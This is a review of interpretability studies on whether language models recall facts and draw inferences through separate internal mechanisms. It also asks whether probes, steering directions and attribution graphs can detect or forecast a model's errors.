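If recall and inference used separate parts of a model, researchers could check which parts had produced an answer and use that to predict errors. Several studies report such a separation. But most compare sets of questions that also differ in subject, format or difficulty, so they may have separated kinds of question instead of mechanisms. Experiments on memorised errors and arithmetic suggest that the mechanisms for recall and inference overlap a good deal.

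### Disabling one ability at a time

The most direct test is to disable part of a model and see what it can no longer do. If disabling one set of components harms only recall, and disabling another harms only reasoning, the two abilities must depend on at least partly different components.

Damage that impairs one task but not the other is weaker evidence of separate mechanisms, because the impaired task may just be more fragile. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) describes the effects of removing whole groups of components from two models. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell to 0% after nearly every removal. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, usually dropped by less than 6%. These results don't show that nearly every group was specialised for maths.

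Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, found losses in both directions. They identified layers, attention heads and neurons that were more active on one kind of question, then disabled them:

| Components disabled | Change in recall | Change in reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall components | −15% | −2% |
| Reasoning components | −3% | −14% |
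| Random components | −2% | −2% |

This is what separate mechanisms should produce, and the comparison with random components shows that general damage doesn't explain it. But the study used only 30 recall and 30 reasoning questions, so each large loss amounts to about four or five questions. According to the abstract, the pattern is consistent across Qwen, LLaMA-3 and Mistral models, but the experiments use only Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and LLaMA and Mistral are listed as future work in the conclusion. The location of the reasoning components is also unclear. They are described as mainly in layers 17 to 27, but only layers 1, 2 and 18 consistently favoured reasoning.

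The two sets of questions also differed in ways other than the need for reasoning. A typical recall question was "What is the capital of France?" Many of the reasoning questions were Linguistics Olympiad puzzles, in which the model had to work out the grammar of a language such as Chickasaw from a few translated sentences. A component that helps a model handle unfamiliar words would look like a reasoning component in this test. Other reasoning questions were closer in subject to the recall questions, but they supplied the facts, so they didn't test latent inference from stored facts. One told the model that Paris is France's capital and that France is in Europe, then asked which continent Paris is in.

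The answer format can change which layers appear to matter, even when the questions stay the same. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed layers from two models and tested them on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions. Only the earliest layers mattered much when the researchers compared the probabilities of the answer options, but the middle and deeper layers also mattered when the models had to write their answers. They conclude that retrieval relies on shallow layers and reasoning on deeper ones. But they scored their main retrieval task by probability and GSM8K, a set of math word problems, by written answers, so the scoring method may explain part of the contrast.

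Models can also recall the same fact through different sets of layers. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) used prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They let only a few layers process Merkel's name and replaced the skipped layers' output with hidden states from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German" instead of "English", Gates's language, those few layers were enough to recall the fact. For most facts, at least two different sets of layers were each enough. Disabling one recall pathway may therefore have little effect.

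### A direction for reasoning

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for the difference in hidden states. They took the hidden state at the last token of each question, just before the model began to answer, and calculated a difference of means:

reasoning direction = average hidden state on reasoning questions − average hidden state on memory questions

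If a hidden state had only two numbers, and the averages for the two kinds of question were (5, 2) and (1, 2), subtracting the second from the first would give the direction (4, 0). Only the first number would distinguish the two kinds. A new question's score is how far its hidden state lies along this direction.

In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the direction separated maths and science problems from factual questions, in both English and Chinese. Scores along the direction also tended to rise with the amount of reasoning a question needed. When GPT-4o rated this amount for one set of questions, the rank correlation between its ratings and the scores was 0.84 in LLaMA3-8B and 0.75 in Mistral-7B. Programming tasks, which probably need both recall and reasoning, scored near the middle.

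The researchers then steered the models by adding a multiple of the direction to the hidden states:

new hidden state = old hidden state + α × reasoning direction

The researchers chose a positive α for reasoning questions and a negative α for memory questions, and tuned its size on separate validation questions. LLaMA3-8B's accuracy rose from 24.2% to 33.5% on one set of reasoning questions and from 33.4% to 35.6% on PopQA, a set of factual questions. Some gains in other models were under one percentage point. The main results don't compare the reasoning direction with random directions of the same size.

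In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026), steering a model between types of reasoning scored 40.0% on a measure of recovered accuracy, while steering it in random directions averaged 31.7%. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.286).

Another problem is that recall and inference questions can differ in length and wording. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) compared maths problems with factual questions in a small Qwen model. Prompt length alone separated the two kinds with an AUROC of 0.994. Nabi then matched 400 questions more closely for length, and a single direction still separated them perfectly. But a classifier that used only the words in the questions reached an AUROC of 0.991, so the direction may partly reflect differences in vocabulary.

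The direction also changed with training. After reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, it had an average cosine similarity of 0.45 with the original, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. A newly calculated direction still separated the questions perfectly. Developers might therefore need to rebuild a detector based on this direction whenever they train the model further.

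Removing these confounds after the fact is difficult. Sahoo and colleagues trained a probe that identified deductive, inductive and abductive questions with 100% accuracy. When they removed information about the dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the response, accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected by chance. They conclude that the probe had detected only format. But each type of reasoning came from its own dataset, so removing information about the dataset also removes information about the type of reasoning. The drop in accuracy therefore can't show whether the probe had detected format or the type of reasoning.

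Hong and colleagues make a better-matched comparison between GSM8K and GSM-Symbolic. GSM-Symbolic contains GSM8K problems with details such as the numbers changed, so the subject and format stay much the same. Steering away from reasoning lowered accuracy more on GSM-Symbolic than on the original problems, and a small amount of this steering slightly improved accuracy on the originals. The researchers suspect that the models had memorised some of the originals. These results are fairly good evidence that the direction is related to reliance on memory, although the new versions could also be harder.

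They also tried to connect the direction with errors. They collected 184 questions that LLaMA3-8B got wrong and whose scores didn't match GPT-4o's ratings, such as a memory question with a high reasoning score. On a question about how fast a sound wave travels if its frequency is four times higher, the model divided the speed by four. After steering towards memory, it correctly answered that the speed stays the same. Steering corrected 21% of the 184 answers, but because all of them were wrong to begin with, it could not have lowered accuracy. For the same reason, the test can't show whether mismatched questions go wrong more often than others, which we would need to know to predict errors.

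### Removing memorised text

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, tried to remove memorised text from a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Their method uses the curvature of the model's loss. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text, and its curvature measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights change in a given direction.

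Changing a part of the weights that many texts rely on harms predictions across the board, so its average curvature is high. A part that matters for only one memorised passage has low average curvature, because changing it barely affects anything else. The researchers split weight matrices in the MLP blocks into components and estimated the curvature of each:

curvature of component ≈ average squared strength of its input × average squared sensitivity of the loss to its output

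In three layers of OLMo-2 7B, they kept the components with the highest curvature, enough to make up 60% of the total, and removed the rest. The model kept these shares of its original scores:

| Task | Share of score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Maths | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

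Most of these tasks differ in format and difficulty, but the factual questions allow a better comparison because the researchers used TriviaQA with and without the relevant Wikipedia page. A difference in subject therefore can't explain why recall suffered more, though the page also makes the questions easier.

Maths doesn't fit a simple division between memory and reasoning, because the edit impaired it more than factual recall. On one problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original model but calculated 20 + 80 + 160 as 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised some arithmetic, or that exact calculation may depend on specialised components that few other tasks use.

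The edit also affected some kinds of fact more than others. Accuracy changed little on common kinds, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% on the chief executives of companies. Merullo and colleagues therefore describe a spectrum from memorisation to reasoning. A fact's position on it seems to depend partly on how common that kind of fact is in the training data.

### Memorised errors that use inference

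An answer can come from memory and still depend on inference. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small models on four-digit addition and two-step questions about invented people. About 5% of the training examples had wrong answers, which the models had to memorise because no general rule would produce them.

Early in training, the addition model added correctly even on the examples with wrong labels, and only later switched to the wrong answers it had memorised. After the switch, the researchers could still read the correct first digit from the second-to-last layer in about 50% of these examples, and the memorised wrong digit in about 10%. In the last layer, they could read the correct digit in about 0% and the memorised one in about 100%.

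A two-step question might ask who Adam's mentor has a crush on. If Adam's mentor is Drew, and Drew has a crush on Helen, the answer is Helen and Drew is the bridge entity. When the researchers removed the bridge entity from the model's hidden states, the model became less likely to give a wrong answer it had memorised, even though recalling that answer shouldn't require the bridge entity. The effect was smaller than on correct answers to new questions, but still substantial.

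Swapping or removing a bridge entity is a standard test for latent inference. This result complicates labelling errors by pathway, because the test could classify one of these memorised errors as a failure of inference.

In the addition model, the researchers traced memorisation to small changes in neurons that normally help with adding. One neuron responded strongly to sums between 7,000 and 9,000. The model had memorised 3536 + 4028 = 6108, although the correct sum is 7564. On that problem alone, memorisation cut the neuron's activation from 2.07 to 0.18, which helped produce the wrong answer. These models were tiny and the wrong answers were random, so the results may not apply to the false facts that large models learn from ordinary text.

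### Arithmetic by many partial rules

Arithmetic in larger models is also hard to classify as recall or inference. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama3-8B and three other models answer short problems such as 226 − 68. They found that the models used a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of partial rules that each slightly favour certain answers, rather than a general procedure like column subtraction or a lookup table of memorised answers.

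For example, one neuron in Llama3-8B responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to the size of one of the numbers or to whether it is even. In this simplified example, the first rule is real, but the other two and all the scores are invented:

| Rule | 148 | 157 | 158 | 168 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The result is between 150 and 180 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
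| The last digits are 6 and 8, so the answer ends in 8 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| The numbers are about 225 and 70, so the answer is between 145 and 165 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

No single rule gives the answer, but 158 wins. If the third rule failed to respond to this problem, 158 and 168 would tie.

To test this account, the researchers switched off all the neurons for one heuristic at a time. Accuracy on problems where that heuristic applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy on other problems usually fell less. The drop was partial because other heuristics still supported the right answer.

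Nikankin and colleagues then compared 50 problems that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. On average, more heuristic neurons applied to the problems it got wrong, so the model did not seem to lack heuristics for them. However, the neurons' total support for the right answer was slightly lower on those problems than on the ones it got right.

So an error can come from the same mechanism as a correct answer, and identifying the mechanism wouldn't distinguish the two. The strength of support might help a little, but the researchers needed to know the right answer to measure it. A practical detector would have to use something else, such as the gap between the model's two highest-scoring answers.

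### Comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m

Partial rules can still make errors predictable. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked seven models which of two lengths or weights was larger. The correct answer depends on the sign of this margin:

margin = difference in log of the numbers + difference in log of the unit sizes

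When 110 cm is compared with 1.2 m, the numbers contribute about +1.96 and the units −2 in base-10 logarithms. The margin is −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly longer. The models made most of their errors when the two cues, number and unit, nearly cancelled out.

A model that converted units imprecisely would also struggle with close comparisons, so the researchers tested whether imprecise conversion or reliance on simple cues better predicted the models' preferences. When Qwen3-4B-Base compared metric lengths that were close, the true margin explained only 2% of the variation in how strongly it preferred one answer, and the two lengths expressed on a common scale explained less than 4%. Two simple cues, which quantity had the larger number and which had the larger unit, together explained 76%.

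The researchers also changed the parts of the hidden states that corresponded to the differences in number and unit. This steered the model's answers more reliably than changing the parts for the converted lengths. The model therefore seems to rely heavily on number and unit as separate cues, although the researchers don't rule out other explanations.

Here, knowing the mechanism helps predict which questions will cause trouble. But once researchers know the rule, they can calculate both cues from the question, without looking inside the model while it answers.

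### Measuring reliance on each pathway

Recall and inference may still depend on partly different components, but the evidence doesn't support labelling every answer as one or the other. Researchers can instead measure how much an answer depends on a stored association or an intermediate step by disrupting each and recording how far the answer's probability falls.

Suppose a model gives "Austin" a probability of 90% on the Dallas question. Disrupting the representation of Texas lowers it to 50%, while disrupting the direct path from Dallas lowers it to 70%. The answer depends on both paths, but more on the one through Texas. The drops of 40 and 20 points need not add up to 90, because the paths may interact or replace each other. The drops also depend on how strongly the researchers intervene, so comparisons between answers need the same kind of intervention each time.

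A score along the reasoning direction is easier to obtain because it needs no intervention, but it may mostly reflect the question. To show that it measures how the model answered, researchers would have to compare it with the effects of interventions across questions with similar wording, format and difficulty.

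## Do wrong answers leave a different trace inside the model?

Wrong answers do leave a different trace on average. Researchers have compared a model's internal computation on right and wrong answers and found differences across hundreds of cases. But the two groups overlap a good deal, the differences vary by task, and a wrong answer often comes from the same components as a right one.

### A detector built from attribution graphs

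Zhao and colleagues at Meta made the most detailed comparison. Their method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification, checks written reasoning one step at a time. They tested it on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a fairly small open model.

They trained a transcoder for each of Llama's 32 MLP blocks, with 131,072 features per block, and replaced the blocks with the transcoders. They then had the model solve problems in writing and built an attribution graph for each step, such as "5 + 9 = 14". They pruned each graph to the parts that accounted for about 80% of the influence on the output.

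These graphs are too complicated to compare by eye, so the researchers reduced each one to a list of measurements, including how many features are active and how strongly, which layers they are in, how densely they connect, and the model's confidence in its next token. Using only these measurements, a classifier built from many small decision trees learned to tell right steps from wrong ones.

The classifier also needed reliable labels. For arithmetic and true-or-false expressions, the researchers kept a step only if a larger model and a computer program agreed on whether it was correct. For the word problems in GSM8K, they relied on the larger model alone. They discarded everything after the first mistake in a solution, because a later step can apply correct arithmetic to a wrong number.

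These are the AUROCs on steps held back from training:

| Task | Share of steps that are wrong | Graph detector | Best alternative | Best probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| True-or-false expressions | 0.2% | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Word problems | 6.6% | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.56 |

On arithmetic and word problems, the best alternative was an "energy" score calculated from the model's raw scores for every possible next token.

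The researchers drew these graphs at the last token of each step, after the model had already written any wrong number, so the graphs may partly capture what the model does after a mistake instead of the computation that caused it. They also tried drawing the graph at the end of the previous step, before the model had written any of the step in question. The AUROC fell to 0.86 on arithmetic and 0.69 on true-or-false expressions but stayed at 0.70 on word problems. This result matters more for forecasting because the graph is drawn before the error appears. It may partly reflect difficulty, though, since a graph could contain signs of a hard calculation whether or not the model is about to get it wrong.

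On arithmetic, the shape of the graph helped least in detecting errors. Leaving out the measurements of how the features connect lowered the AUROC only from 0.92 to 0.91, while leaving out the strength and influence of the features lowered it to 0.88.

### False alarms in use

When set to catch 95% of errors, the arithmetic detector also flagged 37% of correct steps. If a model wrote 10,000 arithmetic steps and 120 were wrong, the detector would catch 114 of the errors but also flag about 3,660 correct steps, so only one flag in 33 would mark a real error.

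The steps the detector doesn't flag are more informative. Of about 6,220 unflagged steps, only six would be wrong, an error rate of 0.1%, compared with 1.2% across all steps. Checking only the flagged steps, 38% of the total, would catch 95% of the errors. On word problems this would save little work, because the detector has to flag 80% of the correct steps to catch 95% of the errors.

This fits what Zhao and colleagues saw when they compressed the measurements into two dimensions. The wrong steps lay in a dense patch inside the much wider spread of correct steps, while another region contained only correct ones. Some graphs are therefore good evidence that a step is right, but few reliably indicate an error. The researchers suggest that in many errors, the computation closely resembles a valid one.

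A calculator could check all 10,000 arithmetic steps with very little computation. The researchers say their method takes too much computation for practical use and present it as a tool for studying errors.

### Different tasks, different traces

The detector worked well only on the kind of task it was trained on. After training on arithmetic, its AUROC on word problems was 0.57, below the energy score's 0.63, even though the word problems involve arithmetic too. Training on word problems and testing on arithmetic gave 0.55. Training on true-or-false expressions and testing on word problems gave 0.44, which is worse than guessing.

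A single detector trained on all three tasks did nearly as well as the specialised ones on arithmetic (0.91) and slightly better on word problems (0.71), but it fell to 0.65 on true-or-false expressions. So one classifier can learn several patterns of error, as long as its training data includes examples of each.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that failures in different tasks produce distinct computational patterns. If so, errors of recall and errors of latent inference might also leave different traces. But the three tasks also differ in wording and layout, and correct steps probably produce different graphs on each. A detector can fail on a new task because the graphs of correct steps look different there, even if the errors have something in common.

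### Two repaired errors

The researchers also used the graphs to correct individual mistakes. Llama had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It added 5 and 9 to get 14, but then multiplied by 7 before adding the other 7, and got 105 instead of 147. The detector flagged the multiplication step. In the graph for that step, the researchers found an unusually active feature in the last layer that was associated with multiplication. When they set that feature to zero and let the model continue from the same point, it wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and then reached 147.

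In the other case, −(5 + (4 × 9)), Llama reached 41 and then calculated −1 − 41 = −42. When the researchers strengthened a multiplication feature, the model multiplied 41 by −1 and got −41.

Multiplication was too strong in one error and too weak in the other, so a detector can't treat an active multiplication feature alone as a sign of trouble. It would also have to check which operation the expression requires at that point.

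Both interventions changed the answer, which is better evidence than a correlation. But silencing a feature in the last layer may have stopped the model from writing "Multiply" and left "Add" as the next most likely word, without changing how it worked out the order of operations. Two examples are also too few to estimate how often such a repair would work, or how often it would spoil a correct step.

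### Shallow graphs in wrong answers

*Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a difference in shape that is easier to interpret. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's prompt. The model can still answer wrongly when the prompt contains the necessary facts.

The researchers used three sets of questions that require combining facts from several passages. For each set, they drew attribution graphs for 500 correct and 500 wrong answers from LLaMA-3 8B. Each node in these graphs represents a token at a particular layer rather than a feature.

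On average, the wrong answers had shallower graphs, meaning the longest chain of influence was shorter. Their graphs also had fewer connections and were more centralised, with more of the influence passing through a single point. Correct answers relied more on the middle layers, roughly 8 to 18, and wrong answers more on the early ones. The results for Qwen-3 8B were similar.

Guo and colleagues interpret the shallow graphs as a sign that the model matched surface features of the text without combining the evidence. They also tested prompts that mixed useful passages with distracting ones. When the model answered wrongly, it often relied on text that superficially resembled the question and was influenced too little by the question itself. A model could then give the birthplace of a film's star when asked for the director's, a mistake that shortcuts can also cause.

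This is some of the better evidence that skipping a step is associated with errors. Differences in difficulty don't obviously explain it, since harder questions should need longer chains, not shorter ones. But prompt length and answer type could also affect a graph's shape. All of these questions also required several facts, and a shallow graph might be normal for a correct answer to a question that needs only one.

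### Failures on ordinary benchmarks

Most studies of a model's internal errors use short or artificial prompts. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, instead looked at small Qwen3 models' failures on four standard benchmarks, which cover following instructions, agent tasks, maths and coding. For each failure, they asked why the model had preferred a wrong token to a better one:

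preference for the error = score of the wrong token − score of the better token

They then divided this difference among the input tokens. In one case, the prompt asked for a travel itinerary in Shakespearean style without commas, and the smallest model wrote a comma anyway. The word "commas" in the instruction did not count against writing one, whereas in a larger model it clearly did.

When the input tokens didn't explain an error, the researchers drew a graph that traced influence through the layers. On three of the benchmarks, they could explain most of the analysed failures from the input tokens alone. On the maths benchmark, many failures remained unexplained even with the graphs. For example, a model estimating 1.0175 to the power of 20 wrote 1.4 correctly, but then wrote 0 instead of 1 as the next digit. The graphs treated each hidden state as a single unit, which was probably too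 coarse to show how the model had calculated the power.

In a subset of 57 failures from three of the benchmarks, the input tokens didn't explain 23 of the errors, and the researchers examined the graphs of those 23 in detail. The graphs didn't fall into clear types. Grouping them by how the preference for the error built up across the layers gave different groups from grouping them by where that preference came from. One fairly consistent pattern was that the largest shifts came in the last six to eight of the 28 layers.

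These were also the failures best suited to the method, because the researchers kept a case only if they could find the first wrong token and a replacement that corrected the answer. On agent tasks, 17% of failures met these criteria, compared with 20% on coding, 21% on instructions and 41% on maths. Even if the researchers had explained every case they analysed, about four-fifths of the failures on the first three benchmarks would remain unexplained.

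Interpreting the results also takes judgement. Two annotators judged whether the input tokens or the graph explained each coding failure. They agreed in 47% of cases before discussing their criteria and in 88% afterwards.

Tan and colleagues found that when a larger model corrected a smaller model's error, the words of the instruction shifted towards supporting the better token. Both models received the same prompt, so the shift can't come from a difference in the question. But part of it follows from the method, because the scores for the words break down the model's preference and have to change when it does.

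The method can diagnose errors but can't forecast them, because it needs to know the better token in advance.

### Why simple probes worked in one study and not another

Zhao and colleagues' probes did barely better than chance on arithmetic. But *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025) reports that similar probes detected errors with over 90% accuracy. Sun and colleagues used Gemma 2 2B, an even smaller model, and additions such as 327 + 471.

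They first trained probes on the hidden state at the equals sign to identify the first digit the model was about to write and the first digit of the correct answer. In the later layers, the best probes identified either digit with over 90% accuracy, even though the test deliberately included many sums that the model got wrong. An error detector could then predict a wrong answer whenever the two digits differed. A probe trained directly to tell right answers from wrong ones also worked, and the most accurate detector reached about 95% accuracy.

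The model often has information about the correct digit when it is about to write a different one. A probe could in principle do the addition itself, so the researchers checked what probes could read at layer 5. Probes there could read the numbers being added almost perfectly, but no probe could read the sum until much later layers. The researchers take this to mean that the model holds partial, noisy information about the answer, which the probe learns to refine.

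Neither study explains why its results differ from the other's, but the set-ups suggest several reasons:

| | Sun and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | One addition | One step in a longer expression |
| Hidden state | At the equals sign, just before the answer | Averaged over all tokens in the step |
| Training examples | Roughly half wrong | About 1% wrong on arithmetic |
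| Best layer for a probe | Late layers | Layer 9 or 12 of 32 on arithmetic, layer 0 on the other tasks |

The most important difference is probably where the researchers probed. Information about a sum is concentrated just before the model writes the result, and averaging over a whole step dilutes it. On two tasks, the best layer was layer 0, which comes before any attention or MLP block. A probe there can only use which tokens appear in the step, so this result suggests that the probes found almost nothing about the computation.

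Averaging can't be the whole explanation, because Zhao and colleagues also tried the last token of each step and got slightly worse results. But that token comes after the answer, and their graphs, unlike a probe, can also draw on features at many earlier positions. A fairer comparison would place a probe just before each result in their data. Until someone does this, the gap between 0.92 and 0.54 is weak evidence on whether graphs are better than good probes.

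Because errors are rare, a classifier has few wrong answers to learn from in training. Their rarity can't have directly lowered the reported AUROC, but it does make accuracy on a balanced set misleading. Gemma gets only about 1% of these additions wrong, so a detector that was right 95% of the time on both correct and wrong sums would raise about five false alarms for every error it caught.

Probes trained on plain additions still reached about 85% accuracy on word problems when the model wrote each step as an equation. That is better transfer than Zhao and colleagues found, but both sets of questions involved only addition, and the researchers again probed the model at the equals sign. When the model wrote its steps freely, the probes' best accuracy fell to 72%.

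Detecting an error was also much easier than correcting it. On the word problems with equations, the detector flagged 178 wrong steps and 22 correct ones. Telling the model that a step looked suspicious and asking it to try again fixed about 21 of the wrong steps and made none of the correct ones wrong.

### When a faulty mechanism outvotes a sound one

In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) used a simple task to explain why a model can write the wrong answer when it has information about the right one. The model has to close the brackets in a line of code, such as `print(str(str(str(123`, which needs four closing brackets. All seven models tested, with up to 7 billion parameters, were perfect on one or two brackets, but most had trouble with three or four. Every version of GPT-2 tested scored 0% on four.

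Each attention layer has several units called heads, and each head adds its own output to the hidden state. Researchers can convert a single head's output into scores for each possible next token. In CodeLlama, a 7-billion-parameter model for programming, one head favoured the right number of brackets almost 100% of the time, while the whole model was right 96% of the time on average, so other parts of the model sometimes overrode a head that favoured the right answer.

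Most heads and neurons were much less reliable. They tended to raise the scores of right and wrong tokens together, which the researchers call noisy promotion. Suppose the right answer is four brackets. A reliable head adds 3 points to the score for four brackets and 1 point to the score for three, while ten unreliable heads each add 0.4 points for four and 0.7 for three. Three brackets wins by 8 points to 7. Doubling the reliable head's contribution puts four brackets ahead by 10 to 9.

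The researchers did much the same in the real models, multiplying the output of the most reliable heads by 1.1 to 2. Strengthening ten heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0% to about 100% on both three and four brackets, so the right answer was already available in the model, but its signal was too weak to determine the output.

Not all errors necessarily arise this way. The researchers found the reliable heads using prompts with the same template as the test prompts, and they warn that the artificial data may have exaggerated the benefit. The same method helped much less with arithmetic in Llama3-8B, where accuracy on addition rose from 82% to 84%.

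*Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar competition in long chains of written reasoning. It tested models on tasks that could be made longer without making any step harder. Most of the extra errors in longer tasks were of one or two kinds. In one 50-step task, for example, 79% of Qwen2.5-7B's errors came from recalling the wrong name.

The researchers compared right and wrong predictions at the points where these errors occurred. They looked for answer-writing heads, which add information about the answer to the hidden state in the later layers. Six of the ten most important answer-writing heads for right predictions were also among the ten most important for wrong ones. When the model was wrong, the correct token and the wrong token both rose from below 10,000th place into the top ten at around the same layers.

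Knowing which attention heads wrote an answer does little to show whether it is right. Right and wrong answers seem to diverge earlier, where some heads strengthen the wrong candidate and weaken the correct one. Switching off one of these heads often restored the right prediction.

Competition between candidate answers may also make an error easier to detect. The wrong predictions tended to come with more uncertainty about the next token, as expected if two candidates had similar probabilities. An associated hallucination can be hard to detect because no other candidate is nearly as probable as the wrong answer.

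Li and colleagues used this uncertainty to decide when to intervene, and trained a small network to choose which head to switch off. Across seven tasks, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy by 6.8 percentage points. When they instead gave the system the exact location of each error, accuracy rose by almost 20 points, from 41.7% to 61.3%. The system missed roughly two-thirds of the possible improvement because it couldn't reliably detect when the model was about to make an error.

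## Does knowing the pathway improve the forecast of an error?

No study seems to have tested directly whether knowing that a model used recall or latent inference helps predict its errors. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) came closest. It found two pathways that carry information about whether an answer is true, and treating them separately improved error detection. The improvement was fairly small where the study had a good control, and some of it may reflect how hard the questions were.

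### Question-anchored and answer-anchored signals

A probe can often tell right answers from wrong ones by reading the hidden states at the answer. Luo and colleagues asked where this signal comes from. Suppose a model names Columbia as the capital of South Carolina. The signal is question-anchored if it depends on attention from the answer back to "capital" and "South Carolina", and answer-anchored if it comes from the answer alone. For example, "Thomas Edison invented the telephone" is recognisably false whatever the question was.

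The researchers sorted the cases by training a probe and then blocking attention from all later tokens to the key words of the question. They classed the signal as question-anchored if the probe's output switched between true and false, and as answer-anchored if it didn't. They tested 12 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of factual questions. Blocking attention to random words in the question had much less effect.

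They also replaced the subject of correctly answered questions, which should make the answers false. This flipped the probe's classification much more often in the question-anchored cases than in the answer-anchored ones. Removing the question hardly changed the probe's output in the answer-anchored cases.

The models were more accurate in the question-anchored cases, which also tended to involve more popular subjects. Luo and colleagues conclude that the signal is mostly question-anchored for facts the model has learned well and answer-anchored for obscure ones.

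The sorting rule could produce part of this difference. Suppose the probe classifies nearly every answer as false without the question. The answers whose classification switches, which form the question-anchored group, would then be mostly those it first classified as true. With a decent probe, most of those answers are correct. Comparing the groups only among answers with the same original classification would remove this problem.

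These two pathways don't correspond to recall and inference. A model could retrieve "Columbia" directly or reach it through a bridge entity, and in both cases the signal that the answer is true could depend on the question.

The probe also reads the hidden states after the model has written its answer, so it detects errors instead of forecasting them. Probes can be much better at the first task than the second. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), probes had an AUROC above 0.98 when detecting errors that researchers had inserted, but they predicted the model's own failures little or no better than chance.

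### How much does the pathway add?

Luo and colleagues used the distinction to build two detectors. The first has one probe trained on question-anchored cases and another trained on answer-anchored cases. A third classifier estimates the probability p that a new case is question-anchored, and the detector combines the two probes accordingly:

error score = p × question-anchored probe's score + (1 − p) × answer-anchored probe's score

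The second detector uses p to strengthen or weaken attention from the answer to the question before a single probe reads the hidden states.

Two probes might beat one simply because combining detectors tends to help. The researchers therefore also tested a pair of ordinary probes that weren't specialised by pathway. These are the AUROCs for Llama-3-8B:

| Questions | One probe | Two ordinary probes | Two pathway probes | Adjusted attention |
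|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| TriviaQA | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| HotpotQA | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Natural Questions | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

In the fairest comparison, between the two kinds of paired probes, specialising by pathway adds only about 0.01 to 0.03. Adjusting attention helps more and accounts for the headline gain of up to 10 percentage points. The largest improvement, from 0.75 to 0.86, came from the smallest Llama model. But adjusting attention also involves learning new attention weights, and the researchers didn't test a version that learns such weights without information about the pathway, so it is unclear how much of the method's advantage comes from the pathway.

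Something other than the pathway may explain even the smaller gain. Answer-anchored cases tend to involve obscure subjects, so the third classifier may partly be detecting obscurity. Adding the subject's popularity to an ordinary detector's inputs would test this.

### Matching the detector to the kind of error

If pathways are hard to identify, sorting errors by their apparent cause might be more useful. Tong and colleagues, who detect errors by removing influential keywords, distinguish four kinds:

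| Kind of error | What goes wrong | Detector that should suit it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge deficit | The model lacks the fact and has no clear preference | Uncertainty or hidden states |
| Wrong knowledge | The model has learned something false | Checking an outside source |
| Context distraction | The model knows the fact, but something in the question favours another answer | Removing keywords, if the distraction is in a few words |
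| Unstable inference | Several answers or lines of reasoning compete, so small changes alter the result | Disagreement between repeated answers, or hidden states |

Models often make mistakes despite knowing the necessary facts. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes a test in which a model had to choose between two scientists. For 76% of the questions, one Claude configuration knew both relevant facts when asked about them separately. It still got 19% of those questions wrong, and these mistakes made up 61% of its errors. These figures imply an error rate of about 40% on the remaining questions, where it was missing at least one fact, which is roughly twice as high.

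Tong and colleagues' results only partly fit their table. On DROP, a reading-comprehension test, context distraction caused 57% of Llama 3.1 8B's errors, and removing keywords was the best method, as expected. But on TriviaQA, wrong knowledge caused 48% of the errors and context distraction only 11%. Removing keywords still reached an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.82 for the best evidence-checking method.

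In another awkward case, GSM8K, context distraction was the most common kind of error (47%), yet removing keywords scored only 0.75, behind the best hidden-state method (0.81) and disagreement between repeated answers (0.79). Tong and colleagues suggest the distraction may be spread over several steps, so removing one phrase has little effect. That is plausible, but it means the kind of error alone doesn't determine which detector works best.

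The labels also come too late for a forecast, because Tong and colleagues assign them after the model has answered, using repeated answers and a separate test of what the model knows. They say the labels aren't meant for choosing a detector for each question. Combining detectors avoids that choice, but on GSM8K it raised the best AUROC only from 0.81 to 0.82.

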